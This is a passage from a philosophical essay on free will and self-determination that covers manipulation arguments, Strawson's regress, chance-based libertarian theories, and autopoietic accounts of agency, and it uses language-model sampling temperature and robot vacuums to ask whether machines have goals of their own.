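McKenna thinks compatibilists shouldn't spend much effort looking for differences, because whatever they say a free agent needs, an incompatibilist can usually change the example so that the manipulated agent has it. He recommends denying the first premise instead, by refusing to accept that Plum clearly isn't free in Case 1.

To make this less shocking, he goes through the cases in reverse order. Plum in Case 4 is a complete human being, capable of remorse, pride and resentment, with a normal moral education. The dispute is over whether such a person is free in a deterministic world, so someone who is undecided should start with an open mind about him. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, she can keep an open mind about Case 1 as well.

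Pereboom answers that keeping an open mind includes being willing to learn from clearer examples, and that Cases 1 and 2 are clearer. McKenna admits that these cases support incompatibilism, but thinks other examples count against it. Religious conversion or the birth of a child can transform someone's values without her choosing the change, and we usually still consider her free. McKenna describes a woman who, as a child, watched a parent die slowly during the early days of chemotherapy. She grew up determined not to waste her life, and regards that experience as a source of her freedom. Pereboom says that we can admire what she has made of her life without holding her responsible for it, but he concedes that most people's reaction to her counts against his view. McKenna would give cases like hers more weight than stories about neuroscientists. This seems reasonable, since we know much more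 about how people like her live and think.

Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, replies to Mele in a similar way. John and Mary conceive Ernie when their contraception fails. Thirty years later he does something that meets every compatibilist condition, and Fischer is inclined to call him responsible. Fischer would say the same if John and Mary had wanted a baby, hoped for a particular sort of baby, or somehow known and intended that he would do this very thing. Fischer also imagines a clinic where a robot with no mental states implants the zygote, and then replaces the robot with Diana. He can't see how her intentions could affect Ernie's responsibility thirty years later.

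Fischer doesn't claim that this proves compatibilism. People who start with Diana's case tend to conclude that ordinary people aren't free, while those who start with John and Mary's tend to conclude that Ernie is free. Fischer calls this a stalemate, which is probably fair as far as determinism is concerned.

The stalemate is less complete if the question is whose goals these are. Unlike the brainwashers, Diana overrode nothing, because Ernie had no earlier values to replace. He can also examine the values he has. Kant's complaint about the foreign hand would apply to him, since Diana planned what he would do. But her plan succeeds only because Ernie thinks the matter through and reaches his own conclusion, and he would reason the same way if the zygote had formed by chance. Beth did have earlier values, and lost them without any chance to defend them. Even so, her new values may become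 her own. If she lives by them for twenty years, and could by then give them up if she came to think they were a mistake, it would be strange to insist that they still belong to the dean.

### Choosing one's own character

Galen Strawson thinks that no history, however good, could make anyone truly self-determining. His argument in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) can be applied to the student who chooses medicine. She chooses it because of the way she is, in particular because she cares more about helping the sick than about money. To be ultimately responsible for her choice, she would have to be responsible for caring about these things as she does, so she would have to have chosen to be like that. But she could only have made that choice on the basis of earlier principles, such as the belief that generosity is admirable, and she would have to have chosen those too. True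 self-determination would therefore require her to complete an infinite series of such choices, which nobody can do.

This argument doesn't assume that determinism is true. If chance played a part in forming her character, she wouldn't have chosen that either.

Most compatibilists deny that being responsible for an action requires being responsible for the character behind it. A judge can be responsible for a ruling because she understood the evidence and would have ruled differently on different evidence, even if she didn't create her own sense of fairness. McKenna makes a related criticism of the requirement that a free agent contribute something to her action that nothing independent of her was ever sufficient to produce. He thinks the requirement may be true, but that it merely expresses what incompatibilists already believe and can't be used to argue for their view.

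Strawson means an unusually strong kind of responsibility, the kind that would make it just to punish some people with eternal torment in hell and reward others with bliss in heaven. Many compatibilists would agree that nobody has that. Dennett argued in *Elbow Room* (1984) that the kinds of free will worth wanting are abilities such as deliberating, learning from mistakes and changing course. If the student discovers that she hates hospitals, it matters a great deal to her that she can leave medicine. She doesn't need to have chosen every preference she bases that decision on, and it is hard to see what extra control she would gain if she had.

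Another puzzle is how anyone could acquire such abilities if nobody starts out with them. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett borrows an argument from David Sanford that seems to prove mammals don't exist. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, but there can't have been infinitely many mammals, so there can't have been any. The mistake is to assume a sharp line between mammals and their non-mammal ancestors. Similarly, a toddler who can hardly question any of her goals can grow into an adult who can question most of them, without ever making a first choice that owed nothing to her upbringing.

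Strawson could reply that ultimate responsibility, unlike being a mammal, doesn't develop gradually, and he would be right given the standard he has set. But neither the student who leaves medicine nor a thermostat meets that standard, so we need a different one to explain why she has more say over her goals than the thermostat does.

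## Chance and freedom, 1934 to the present: why unpredictability is not self-determination

If determinism is true, the student's choice of career doesn't seem to be up to her. Peter van Inwagen (2009), in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, compares her situation to a road that seems to fork into several branches. Only one branch connects to the road she is on, and it would take a miracle to reach any of the others.

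It is tempting to conclude that she would be free if nothing settled her choice in advance. But then she could have had exactly the same thoughts, values and memories and chosen law instead of medicine. Nothing about her would explain why she chose medicine, so it looks like luck that she did. Either way, the choice doesn't seem to be up to her. This dilemma is especially awkward for libertarians, who in this debate are people who think that free will exists and that it requires determinism to be false. (The name has nothing to do with politics.)

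### Hobart's demon

In *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (1934), the American philosopher Dickinson Miller, writing as R. E. Hobart, argued that an undetermined choice would be less free than a determined one. To the extent that a decision has no cause, he wrote, it doesn't come from what the person is or cares about. He compared it to a decision put into the person's mind by a "freakish demon", or to the person's legs suddenly carrying him somewhere he didn't want to go.

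Hobart supports this with the way we blame ourselves. When we say "How thoughtless of me!" or "How selfish!", we mean that the act came from a bad trait. An act that came from nowhere would not be evidence of our traits, so the reproach would make no sense. A libertarian might answer that an inner self makes the decision and can rise above the person's character. Hobart compares libertarians to some German villagers who, after their pastor had explained how a steam engine worked, asked whether there was a horse inside. He argues that if the inner self follows its own preferences, they determine the decision, and if it doesn't, the decision again comes from nowhere.

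Hobart claims only that any gaps in determinism would reduce our freedom, not that determinism is true. He makes a good case that a choice has to come from a person's character to be her own. That may not be enough, since Beth's twelve-hour days also come from her character once the dean's brainwashers have altered it. His demon example is also most convincing if an undetermined choice has no cause at all, but a person's reasons might make a choice likely without guaranteeing it.

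### A thousand replays

Van Inwagen's replay argument, from an article of 2000, applies to choices of this kind too. Alice is deciding whether to lie. Nothing determines what she will do, and she lies. Now suppose that God returns the universe a thousand times to the exact state it was in just before her decision, and lets events take their course. Alice will lie in some of the replays and tell the truth in others. In an illustration by Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, she lies in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000, so the proportion seems to be settling at around 0.3. Buchak sets out the argument in steps that come to this:

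1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the proportion of lies would almost certainly settle towards some number as the replays went on.
2. If it would, then just before she chose there was a definite probability that she would lie.
3. An act that has a definite probability in advance is like the result of tossing a biased coin, and isn't free.
4. So if Alice's choice is undetermined, it isn't free.

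Van Inwagen also thinks determinism would rule out free will, yet he is sure we have free will. He therefore calls it a mystery.

Most critics have attacked the third step, but Buchak attacks the first. When we toss a coin repeatedly, we expect the proportion of heads to settle because we assume the coin has the same probability of landing heads every time. Van Inwagen can't assume this about Alice, because it is what he is trying to prove. She might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The proportion of lies would then swing between about 9% and 91% forever. Buchak suggests that libertarians could say free acts have no probability in advance.

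She is right that the first step needs an argument, but this does little to make Alice's choice her own. If Alice's lies came in longer and longer runs for no reason, she would have no more control than if she lied 30% of the time. Either way, she starts every replay with the same reasons, and nothing about her explains why one replay ends differently from another.

In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo makes a similar argument without relying on the word "chance", which some critics think van Inwagen uses in two senses. In Shabo's example, Clara is deciding whether to accept a bet. Scientists have secretly put a device in her head that works only half the time. When it works, it scrambles her deliberation and makes her equally likely to accept or decline. When it fails, she decides for herself, and by coincidence the odds are also even. Shabo argues that libertarians can't plausibly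 explain why her decision is up to her when the device fails but not when it works.

The two cases differ in at least one way. When the device fails, the odds depend on Clara's reasons, so a better bet would make her more likely to accept. When it works, the odds are even however good the bet is. Clara therefore has some control when the device fails, but it comes from her reasons affecting the odds, not from the outcome being open, and libertarians need the openness itself to contribute something.

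### Trying to do two things at once

Robert Kane argues that chance does contribute something when a person is torn between two choices. In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to the meeting. Kane suggests that the two efforts involve separate networks in her brain, and that interference between them makes the outcome undetermined. Because she is trying to make both choices, she succeeds in something she was trying to do whichever one she makes. According to The Information Philosopher's *Robert Kane’s Libertarianism*, she can take responsibility for either choice because she has excellent reasons for both.

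Kane compares this to a man who hits a glass table, trying to break it. Whether the glass breaks may be a matter of chance, but if it does, he broke it, and he can't use chance as an excuse. Kane calls choices like the businesswoman's self-forming actions, because they shape the character that settles many of her later choices. He also uses them to answer Strawson's regress. If he is right, a person's character comes partly from her own earlier choices, which her character at the time didn't determine.

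In the luck objection, which Alfred Mele has pressed, a second businesswoman is exactly like the first up to the moment of choice. The first stops to help, and the second goes to her meeting. Since they didn't differ beforehand, the difference between them seems to be luck. Kane can reply that each did what she was trying to do, for her own reasons. This is a good reply to Hobart, since neither woman's choice is like something a demon put into her mind.

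It is less successful as an account of self-formation. If the first woman becomes braver because she stopped, she owes her bravery partly to luck, and she had no more control than her double over which kind of person she became. The table example doesn't help here, because the man was trying to do only one thing. If he had also been trying to keep the glass intact, it would be odd to credit him with whatever happened to it.

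### Chance before the decision

Two-stage models move chance to an earlier point in the decision. Thoughts and options first occur to a person partly by chance. She then weighs them, and her judgement determines what she does. William James suggested something similar in the nineteenth century, and Dennett and Mele later developed versions of the idea, although neither was committed to libertarianism.

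Suppose the student happens to remember how much she enjoyed visiting her grandmother's hospital ward, and this leads her to choose medicine. In some replays the memory doesn't come to mind, and she chooses law. Each choice makes sense given what was on her mind, and chance never comes between her judgement and her action. This avoids Hobart's problem and leaves more than one future open.

But it is still luck whether she remembers the ward. Her control comes from the second stage, and a compatibilist can accept everything that happens there. The first stage does not seem to need real indeterminism either. A deterministic process that shuffled her memories unpredictably would bring just as many options to mind. Chance may still be useful, since someone who always thinks of the same three careers might never consider the one that would suit her best. Chance can bring a new goal to mind, but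 she has to decide whether to adopt it.

### Turning up the temperature

Language models make it possible to separate unpredictability from preference exactly. Suppose that an agent repairing a program can patch a function, rewrite it or ask the user for advice, and that the language model inside it gives these options scores of 2, 1 and 0. A higher score means that the model favours the option more. (Real models score words and parts of words, not whole plans, but the arithmetic is the same.) The usual way to turn scores into probabilities is

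P(*i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ [exp(*s*₁ / *T*) + exp(*s*₂ / *T*) + exp(*s*₃ / *T*)]

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of option *i*, and exp means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. *T* is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user usually chooses. Each option's probability is its exponential divided by the total of all three. If *T* is 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. If *T* is 2, they are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 5.37.

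| Option | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the function | 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Rewrite it | 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Ask the user | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Doubling the temperature makes the agent harder to predict but doesn't change the scores. If the scores are the nearest thing it has to preferences, its preferences haven't changed, and it hasn't gained any way to revise them. It has only become less likely to act on the strongest one, and now patches the function about half the time instead of two thirds of the time.

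Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, argues that indeterminism in human choices, insofar as it makes any difference, makes people respond less well to their reasons. If you have good reasons to choose A over B, but they don't determine your choice, you may choose B instead. This seems right when one option is better, but in a game like rock paper scissors a player may have a good reason to be unpredictable.

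A thousand runs at temperature 1 would produce about 665 patches, 245 rewrites and 90 requests for advice, much as Alice's replays produce a certain proportion of lies. Yet the process may be deterministic. Computers usually get their "random" numbers from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so running the agent again with the same seed and conditions should produce the same choice. We could replace the formula with a quantum device whose output is undetermined. This might satisfy a libertarian's demand for indeterminism, but it would give the agent no more control over what it does.

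The choices can also affect later scores, because the model's output becomes part of its later input. An agent that happens to rewrite one function may then be more likely to rewrite others. This is a little like Kane's self-forming actions, in that an open outcome shapes what the agent is inclined to do afterwards, but we would not say that the agent had formed its own character.

Reading a test result might change the scores to 0, 2 and 1, so that the agent favours a rewrite. The agent would then be responding to a reason, which it can do at any temperature, even one so low that it almost always takes the highest-scoring option. So if such an agent does govern its goals, we should look for evidence in how its scores change rather than in how much its choices vary.

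### Flies in an empty arena

Animals also vary their behaviour when nothing around them changes. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, studied this in fruit flies. They glued each fly to a small copper hook and hung it in the middle of a white, evenly lit cylinder, where it flapped its wings but couldn't go anywhere. An instrument measured how hard the fly tried to turn left or right over 30 minutes. Thirteen flies saw only white. Another thirteen saw a single stripe, and a third group of thirteen saw a uniform pattern, both of which moved when the flies tried to turn.

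Even the flies that saw only white made sudden turns. Maye and colleagues found more long intervals between these turns than we might expect if the turns were simply noise in the fly's nervous system, occurring at random like the clicks of a Geiger counter. A random process can also produce many long intervals if its rate drifts at random, so they shuffled the intervals, keeping their lengths but destroying their order. The shuffled sequences didn't reproduce the structure of the originals, so the timing of a turn depended partly on earlier turns.

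They then used part of each record to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models, in which a small change can have a disproportionately large effect, did better than linear ones, slightly for the intervals and more clearly for the continuous record of the fly's turning force. Maye and colleagues concluded that the fly's brain generates the turns itself, through an unstable nonlinear process with some noise added.

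This is good evidence against the idea that a fly only responds to stimuli, with some random error. Maye and colleagues call the result "genuine spontaneity" and even mention "voluntariness". But they also say the process behind it may well be deterministic. The weather is unpredictable in a similar way, because tiny differences grow until they change the outcome. So the experiment doesn't show that a fly could have turned left with its brain in exactly the state that led it to turn right.

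A later experiment looks more like a replay of the same choice, because it tested flies twice. In a maze with one light arm and one dark arm, about 70% of flies choose the light. Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021), in *Collective action or individual choice*, retested both the flies that had chosen the light and those that had chosen the dark, and concluded that individual character and spontaneity both contribute to the choice. However, a fly on its second run is older and has already been through the maze. No experiment can restore its brain to exactly the same state, so repeated testing can't show whether its choice was undetermined.

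Maye and colleagues point out that mixing short and long intervals between turns, much as the flies did, is an efficient way to search for scattered food, and that erratic turns make a female house fly harder for a male to catch. If the turns serve purposes like these, unpredictability helps flies reach goals that evolution gave them, much as tumbling helps *E. coli* find sugar. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a fly can question those goals. Maye and colleagues recommend that designers build similar mechanisms into artificial agents. This might make the agents better at searching, but the designers would still decide what the agents search for.

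### Open options at a higher level

Christian List argues in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that freedom doesn't require indeterminism in physics, because a system can be deterministic in its smallest parts and still have several options open to it as an agent. Suppose that a brain can be in either of two exact physical states that both count as "wondering whether to help". The first always leads to helping and the second to walking on, so "wondering whether to help" has two possible futures even though each physical state has only one. List illustrates this with a diagram of a system whose detailed histories never branch. When he groups the detailed states into broader ones, the histories of the broader states do branch.

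One objection is that the second option exists only because our description leaves out the brain's physical state. If we knew that state, we would know what the person was going to do. List replies that whether a system is deterministic at a given level depends only on whether its state at that level determines what happens next at that level. Economists and psychologists explain behaviour as a choice between options, and he thinks we should accept that the options are real if our best explanations need them.

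This is a version of the explanatory view and a reasonable account of how those sciences use the word "possible". But it won't reassure someone who is worried that the past and the laws of nature determine what we do, because a person in the first physical state is still certain to help. Branching of this kind is also very common. A die described only as being in the air has six possible futures. List accepts that open options aren't enough for free will, and also requires that the system be an intentional agent and that its intentions make a difference to what it does.

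In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), List uses the same reasoning to argue that an AI system could have free will even if its algorithms were deterministic. The system would not have to be unpredictable either. List's friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink at a restaurant, because they know what he likes, but he still chooses it.

Kokko objects that List has not solved the luck problem. List's answer to that problem, which he developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz, is that having an option doesn't make an agent likely to take it at random, because the agent can endorse one option while others remain available. When Martin Luther refused to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church, he reportedly said that he could do no other. On List's reading, Luther could have renounced it but could not have endorsed doing so.

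Kokko asks whether Luther might still have given in with the same psychology, including the same endorsements. If so, he was lucky that he didn't. If not, his psychology determined his choice, and List says that free will is incompatible with determinism at the level of agency. List can point out that Luther's intention made the difference to what he did. But the same dilemma arises when we ask whether the same beliefs and values could have led him to form a different intention.

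Kokko's solution is to distinguish the options from the process that chooses between them. The options should be open, meaning that only the person's own reasoning rules any of them out, and that reasoning should determine which one she takes. People normally expect this when they deliberate, because they don't yet know what they will choose but hope to choose whatever seems best. A kleptomaniac may have good reasons not to steal, but if she will steal no matter what she concludes, her reasoning makes no difference. Kokko admits that this won't satisfy everyone who thinks that determinism threatens freedom. The solution is close to Hobart's view, although Kokko puts more emphasis on whether the process responds to reasons.

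When we apply this to goals, much depends on whether a goal is one of the options or part of the process that chooses between them. The student can treat her career as an option and ask whether to give it up. Dennett's chess computer can choose among many moves, but the goal of winning is built into how it chooses. If its programmers made it pick some moves at random, it would be harder to predict and probably easier to beat, but it still couldn't consider whether winning was worth pursuing.

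## Living organisation, 1974 to 2026: the claim that only self-maintaining systems have real goals

A chess computer that loses a game carries on as before, but a bacterium that runs out of food eventually falls apart. Several biologists and philosophers think this difference decides which systems have real goals, because they hold that a system has goals of its own only if what it does helps to keep it in existence. Some of them call this "self-determination", which makes their theory the main modern defence of the strict view. The theory draws on Kant's description of an organism as something whose parts produce one another, and on Jonas's claim that an organism must act to exist.

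### How a cell keeps itself going

An *E. coli* cell in a drop of sugary water takes in sugar through proteins in its membrane. Enzymes break the sugar down, and the cell uses the energy and raw materials to make more enzymes, membrane and transport proteins. All of these wear out, so the cell has to keep replacing them.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of organisation "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, and published a model of it with Ricardo Uribe in 1974. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes that makes components, which in turn regenerate the network and set it apart from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions make the membrane, which stops the reacting chemicals from drifting away. A car factory makes cars rather than its own parts, so it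 isn't autopoietic.

Maturana and Varela didn't think that autopoiesis gave a cell any purposes. But in 2002, according to Barrett's *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Varela and Andreas Weber proposed a teleological reading of autopoiesis, inspired by Jonas, which the philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo and his colleagues developed further.

Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production (autopoiesis) isn't enough. A cell that rebuilt its membrane at a fixed rate would stay alive as long as the rebuilding kept up with the damage, but it would do nothing about worsening conditions. Di Paolo calls a system adaptive if it can respond to such conditions before they destroy it. An adaptive cell might swim somewhere else or switch to digesting another sugar. Tomczyk notes that Di Paolo treats autopoiesis as all or nothing but adaptivity as a matter of degree.

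A third idea describes more exactly how the parts of a cell depend on one another. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) define a constraint as something that acts on a process but stays the same in the relevant respect while the process lasts. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. A pipe also constrains the flow of water, but the water doesn't make the pipe, whereas the processes in a cell make the cell's constraints. They call this closure, meaning that the constraints depend on and help to maintain one another.

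Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how the processes in a free-living cell depend on one another in a circle. Metabolism makes proteins and lipids, which fold and assemble properly only if the chemical conditions inside the cell are right. Transport across the membrane maintains those conditions, and it requires a membrane and working proteins, whose components come from metabolism. The cell is "closed" only in the sense that its processes form this circle, since matter and energy constantly pass through it.

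Mossio develops the idea further with Leonardo Bich in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (2017). They say that because the constraints maintain each other, the whole organisation constrains itself and therefore determines itself. They think this gives teleology a basis in nature.

### Norms that nobody assigned

The argument from self-maintenance to goals goes roughly as follows:

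1. A cell exists only as long as certain processes go on in it.
2. The cell's own organisation fixes which processes these are, whatever an observer thinks of them.
3. So there is something these processes have to do if the cell is to continue, and they can fail to do it.
4. So the cell has norms that nobody assigned to it, and conditions can be good or bad for it.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), contrast the cell with a planet, which cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. The cell can't break those laws either, but it can fail to recover from a disturbance.

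This account also explains how an organ can malfunction without referring to ancestors. The liver and lungs can't survive unless the heart pumps blood at a suitable rate, so a heart that pumps too slowly is failing to perform its function. On this account, the heart of Swampman, the replica that lightning makes by accident, has a function from its first beat, and when he walks to the tap he is seeking something his body needs. That is an advantage over Millikan's theory, at least for anyone who thinks that Swampman wants the water.

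The step from 3 to 4 is the weakest. A candle flame lasts only as long as wax melts and rises up the wick, and the flame's own heat melts the wax, yet it sounds odd to say that wax is good for the flame. Defenders can reply that a cell has many constraints and a flame very few, but they would still have to explain why having more of them turns a condition for existing into a benefit. Adaptivity is a better answer, because an adaptive cell responds to the difference between better and worse conditions, and a flame does not. A thermostat also responds to conditions, but the temperature of the room doesn't affect whether the thermostat continues to exist. Responding to conditions that decide its own survival is a real property of the cell that flames and thermostats lack, though it doesn't prove that anything matters to the cell.

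### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues turn these ideas into a test with three conditions, which they derive from the view that an agent is a system that does something by itself according to goals or norms.

*Individuality* means that the system sets itself apart from its surroundings. A gas in a container lacks individuality because the container holds it together. A desk, a lamp and a pen form one "workplace" only because we group them that way. If every system needed an observer to mark its boundary, we would have to ask who marks the observer's boundary.

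*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. It need not supply the energy. The cyberneticists of 1943 had classed a soaring bird as passive, but a bird that tilts its wings to ride the wind is surely doing something. Measuring which side has more influence on the other doesn't work well either, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues use three equations instead, which in simplified form are:

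d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Here *S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each affects how the other changes, which is true of any two things that interact. In the third, the system temporarily changes *p*, which stands for some of the conditions that govern the interaction. Before the dive, the ground holds the diver up. Her leg muscles change *S*, which changes *p*, and she is then in free fall. Someone who slips doesn't alter the conditions in this way. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable, so the asymmetry is partly a matter of description.

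*Normativity* means that the system regulates its interaction by a norm that comes from its own organisation. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they don't serve any norm of hers, so they aren't actions. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what it needs, but the mother provides it.

An agent has to meet all three conditions, which together describe a self-sustaining organisation that adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help sustain it.

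### A bacterium and a robot vacuum cleaner

When there is no gradient to follow, *E. coli* typically runs for about a second and then tumbles for about a tenth of a second. It swims at very roughly 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a second. Suppose, for simplicity, that it can only move straight towards or away from the sugar, and that runs last 1.5 seconds towards it and 1 second away. One run each way takes it 30 micrometres forward and 20 back. With two tumbles, this takes 2.7 seconds, so each second it gets closer to the sugar by a little under 4 micrometres, or nearly twice its own length.

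The cell does this without steering. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it has no access to its own movement through space and can respond only to the rise and fall of a chemical level.

A robot vacuum cleaner looks more sophisticated. It maps the room, steers around chair legs, and returns to its charging dock when its battery runs low.

| Condition | *E. coli* swimming towards sugar | Robot vacuum cleaner |
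|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Passes; it makes its own membrane and other parts | Fails; a factory made its parts, and they don't make or repair one another |
| Interactional asymmetry | Passes; its motors change how it moves through the gradient | Passes in a loose sense, since it drives and steers itself, but strictly only an individual can meet this condition |
| Normativity | Passes, if the swimming is tied to the cell's upkeep | Fails for cleaning, which does nothing for the robot; docking is a closer call |

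Docking helps keep the robot running, so it looks a little like eating. The difference is supposed to be that a robot with a flat battery still exists, and its owner can charge it two years later and set it to work. Bacteria aren't quite as different from this as the theory suggests, since laboratories routinely keep *E. coli* in freezers for years and revive it by thawing. But at room temperature a bacterium, unlike a robot, has to keep working to stay in one piece.

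There is also reason to doubt that the bacterium meets the normativity condition. Barandiaran and colleagues use the example of a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. But in 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutants of *E. coli* that couldn't use the sugar galactose still swam towards it. The receptors respond to the sugar itself, whether or not the cell benefits from it. The swimming therefore seems to be produced by a subsystem with a fixed rule, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that such a subsystem acts on the agent like an external constraint. They list reflexes as an unsolved problem for their definition.

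The bacterium probably passes, because its metabolism powers its motors and it puts more resources into swimming when food is poor. But its rule for tumbling and the robot's rule for docking are more alike than they appear in the table. Both are fixed rules that usually keep the system going, and neither system checks whether its rule does so. The main difference is that the bacterium builds and repairs itself.

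### From metabolism to habits

Most human goals have little to do with metabolism. A man at a party may walk to a café because he wants ginger ale and the host has none, and then search the kitchen for his favourite glass, even though tap water would have met his cells' needs just as well. The 2009 definition allows for such goals because it doesn't require the processes that sustain one another to be chemical. They could be habits, for example.

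*Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (Barandiaran and Rama, 2025), the source of the ginger ale example, builds a theory on this possibility. Repeating an action strengthens the connections in the brain and muscles that make a person do it again. A habit therefore maintains itself somewhat as a river does, where the water deepens the bed and the bed channels more water. Barandiaran and Rama say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but that a large web of interdependent habits can have an identity to maintain. An action is then good or bad for the web depending on whether it helps hold the web together.

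Within the web, they treat a goal as an attractor, a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points. Being an attractor isn't enough, because death would then be the main goal of every living thing. So they also require that the goal shape the behaviour from the start, and that the agent be able to make up for disturbances and try another route if the first is blocked. When the behaviour stops, success or failure must make a difference to what the agent does next. An agent that succeeds moves on to something else that fits with its other goals, while one that fails tries again in a different way, or gives up and is frustrated or relieved.

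The theory's test case is a mistake that babies make between about 8 and 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the baby watches, and after a few seconds the baby reaches for A. On this theory the baby really is trying to get the toy, because babies adjust their movements if someone moves the box they are reaching for, and they look at the adults more just after searching in the wrong place. The error is a lack of coordination between a habit of reaching for A and a short-lived memory of B. Nobody would explain the baby's goal by metabolism, and the theory can explain the error without appealing to what reaching did for the baby's ancestors.

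The requirements about stopping are the most useful part for comparing organisms with machines. Barandiaran and Rama say that a robot that halts after finishing a task may just have reached the end of its instructions. Some robot vacuum cleaners do more than halt when they can't get under a sofa. They may try from the other side, then mark the area as blocked and go on to the next room. But failing to clean under the sofa doesn't weaken anything that holds the robot together, so by this theory its goal is still the owner's or the designer's, however flexibly it behaves.

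Some habits sustain themselves at the expense of the person who has them. The unwilling addict's drug-taking is a very robust habit, and his other habits may have grown up around it. If the norm is that his web of habits should hold together, giving up the drug isn't obviously good for him. He thinks it would be, and he may be prepared to give up his whole way of life to stop. Defenders of the theory would have to say that his wish to stop belongs to a better-organised part of the web, but that may not be true.

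Once the norms can come from habits, there is also no obvious reason why the system has to be alive. Tomczyk suggests that an artificial agent, if one is ever made, would work just like an organism without being biologically alive. So the theory excludes today's vacuum cleaners because of how they are organised, not because of what they are made of.

### Jaeger's case against algorithms

Jaeger reaches a much more sweeping conclusion about machines. He argues that an organism's primary goal is to go on existing, and that nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm gets its instructions, objective, data and environment from people, so it always acts on somebody's behalf. He applies this to language models too, because programmers set the task of predicting text, even though it is a very broad one. In his view, making a model larger or giving it more data won't make it an agent, because agency depends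 on how a system is organised.

He accepts that software might simulate autopoiesis, and mentions formal systems in which operations can rewrite the program's own rules. But engineers design computers to keep software and hardware separate so that the same machine can run any program, and a program doesn't build the machine that runs it. Cells have no such separation, because their genes code for enzymes, some of which copy and read the genes. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) similarly argue in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that the apparent agency of machines reflects the agency of the people who made them.

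Jaeger combines a claim about where goals come from with a claim about self-manufacture, but a system could manufacture itself and still have a goal that came from outside. Suppose chemists build a living bacterium from scratch and design it to swim towards spilled oil and digest it. People chose its goal, so by the test of origin that goal comes from outside, but the bacterium makes and repairs itself as well as any other does. Jaeger would presumably count it as an agent, since he predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory. If he would, his argument depends on self-manufacture, and the fact that people write an algorithm's objective isn't decisive.

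Jaeger's claim that organisms from bacteria to humans can set their own goals also depends on what "set" means. He shows that nobody else set the bacterium's goal of staying alive, but it doesn't follow that the bacterium set it.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, offers another reason to think that hardware matters. He argues that random physical fluctuations help drive what living things do, while a digital computer has to suppress them so that they don't corrupt its code. He thinks real desire depends on being driven in part by such fluctuations. But fire, his simplest picture of life, is full of them, and he accepts that it lacks purposive intelligence. He would say that structure has to be added. It is still unclear why a thirsty person's desire for water should depend on noise in her neurons instead of on that structure.

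Jaeger also forecasts severe limits on what algorithms will be able to do, and progress since 2023 counts against that forecast. His argument about goals doesn't depend on it, because a machine could be extremely capable and still work only for other people's ends.

### Chemistry that maintains itself

In some chemical mixtures, molecule A speeds up the production of B, and B speeds up the production of A. Chemists call this autocatalysis. In *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021), García-Valdecasas argues that such non-living processes meet the defining features of autopoiesis without having any purposes. If he is right, autopoiesis can't be what gives organisms their purposes.

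One reply is that A and B don't make the flask that holds them, so they fail the individuality condition just as the gas does. They also do nothing to find more raw material. Mossio and Bich think it highly unlikely that closure occurs outside biology, though they accept that it is controversial whether simpler self-organising systems have some lesser form of self-determination. These replies deal with the mixture in the flask, but they would be weaker against a droplet that made its own skin and drifted towards its raw materials. It is hard to say at what point such a droplet would acquire goals.

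García-Valdecasas also objects that these theories can't identify who ultimately benefits. When a tadpole turns into a frog, the cells of its tail die. Each cell had been maintaining itself, as had the tadpole, so the death is bad by the cell's standard but good by the animal's. Mossio and Bich allow that a symbiosis or an ecosystem might achieve closure too, in which case a pond could have goals. A defender can consistently accept that all these systems have norms and that the norms sometimes conflict, but this makes real goals much more common than the strict view seemed to imply.

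His last objection is that self-organising processes tend to use up the conditions they depend on, as a fire burns its fuel. His preferred theory, teleodynamics, requires several such processes linked so that each limits the others. This standard is stricter than autocatalysis and might deal with the flask. Like closure, though, it concerns how a system keeps going, and a system could meet it without having any influence over what it pursues.

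### Natural selection as a rival explanation

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) make a more radical criticism in *Biological agency*, published in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*. They argue that natural selection already explains why organisms behave as if they had goals. Bacteria, for example, swim towards sugar because those that did so left more descendants. The only other goal-directedness they recognise depends on mental representations, which they think only animals with complex nervous systems have, so they conclude that "biological agency" has nothing left to explain.

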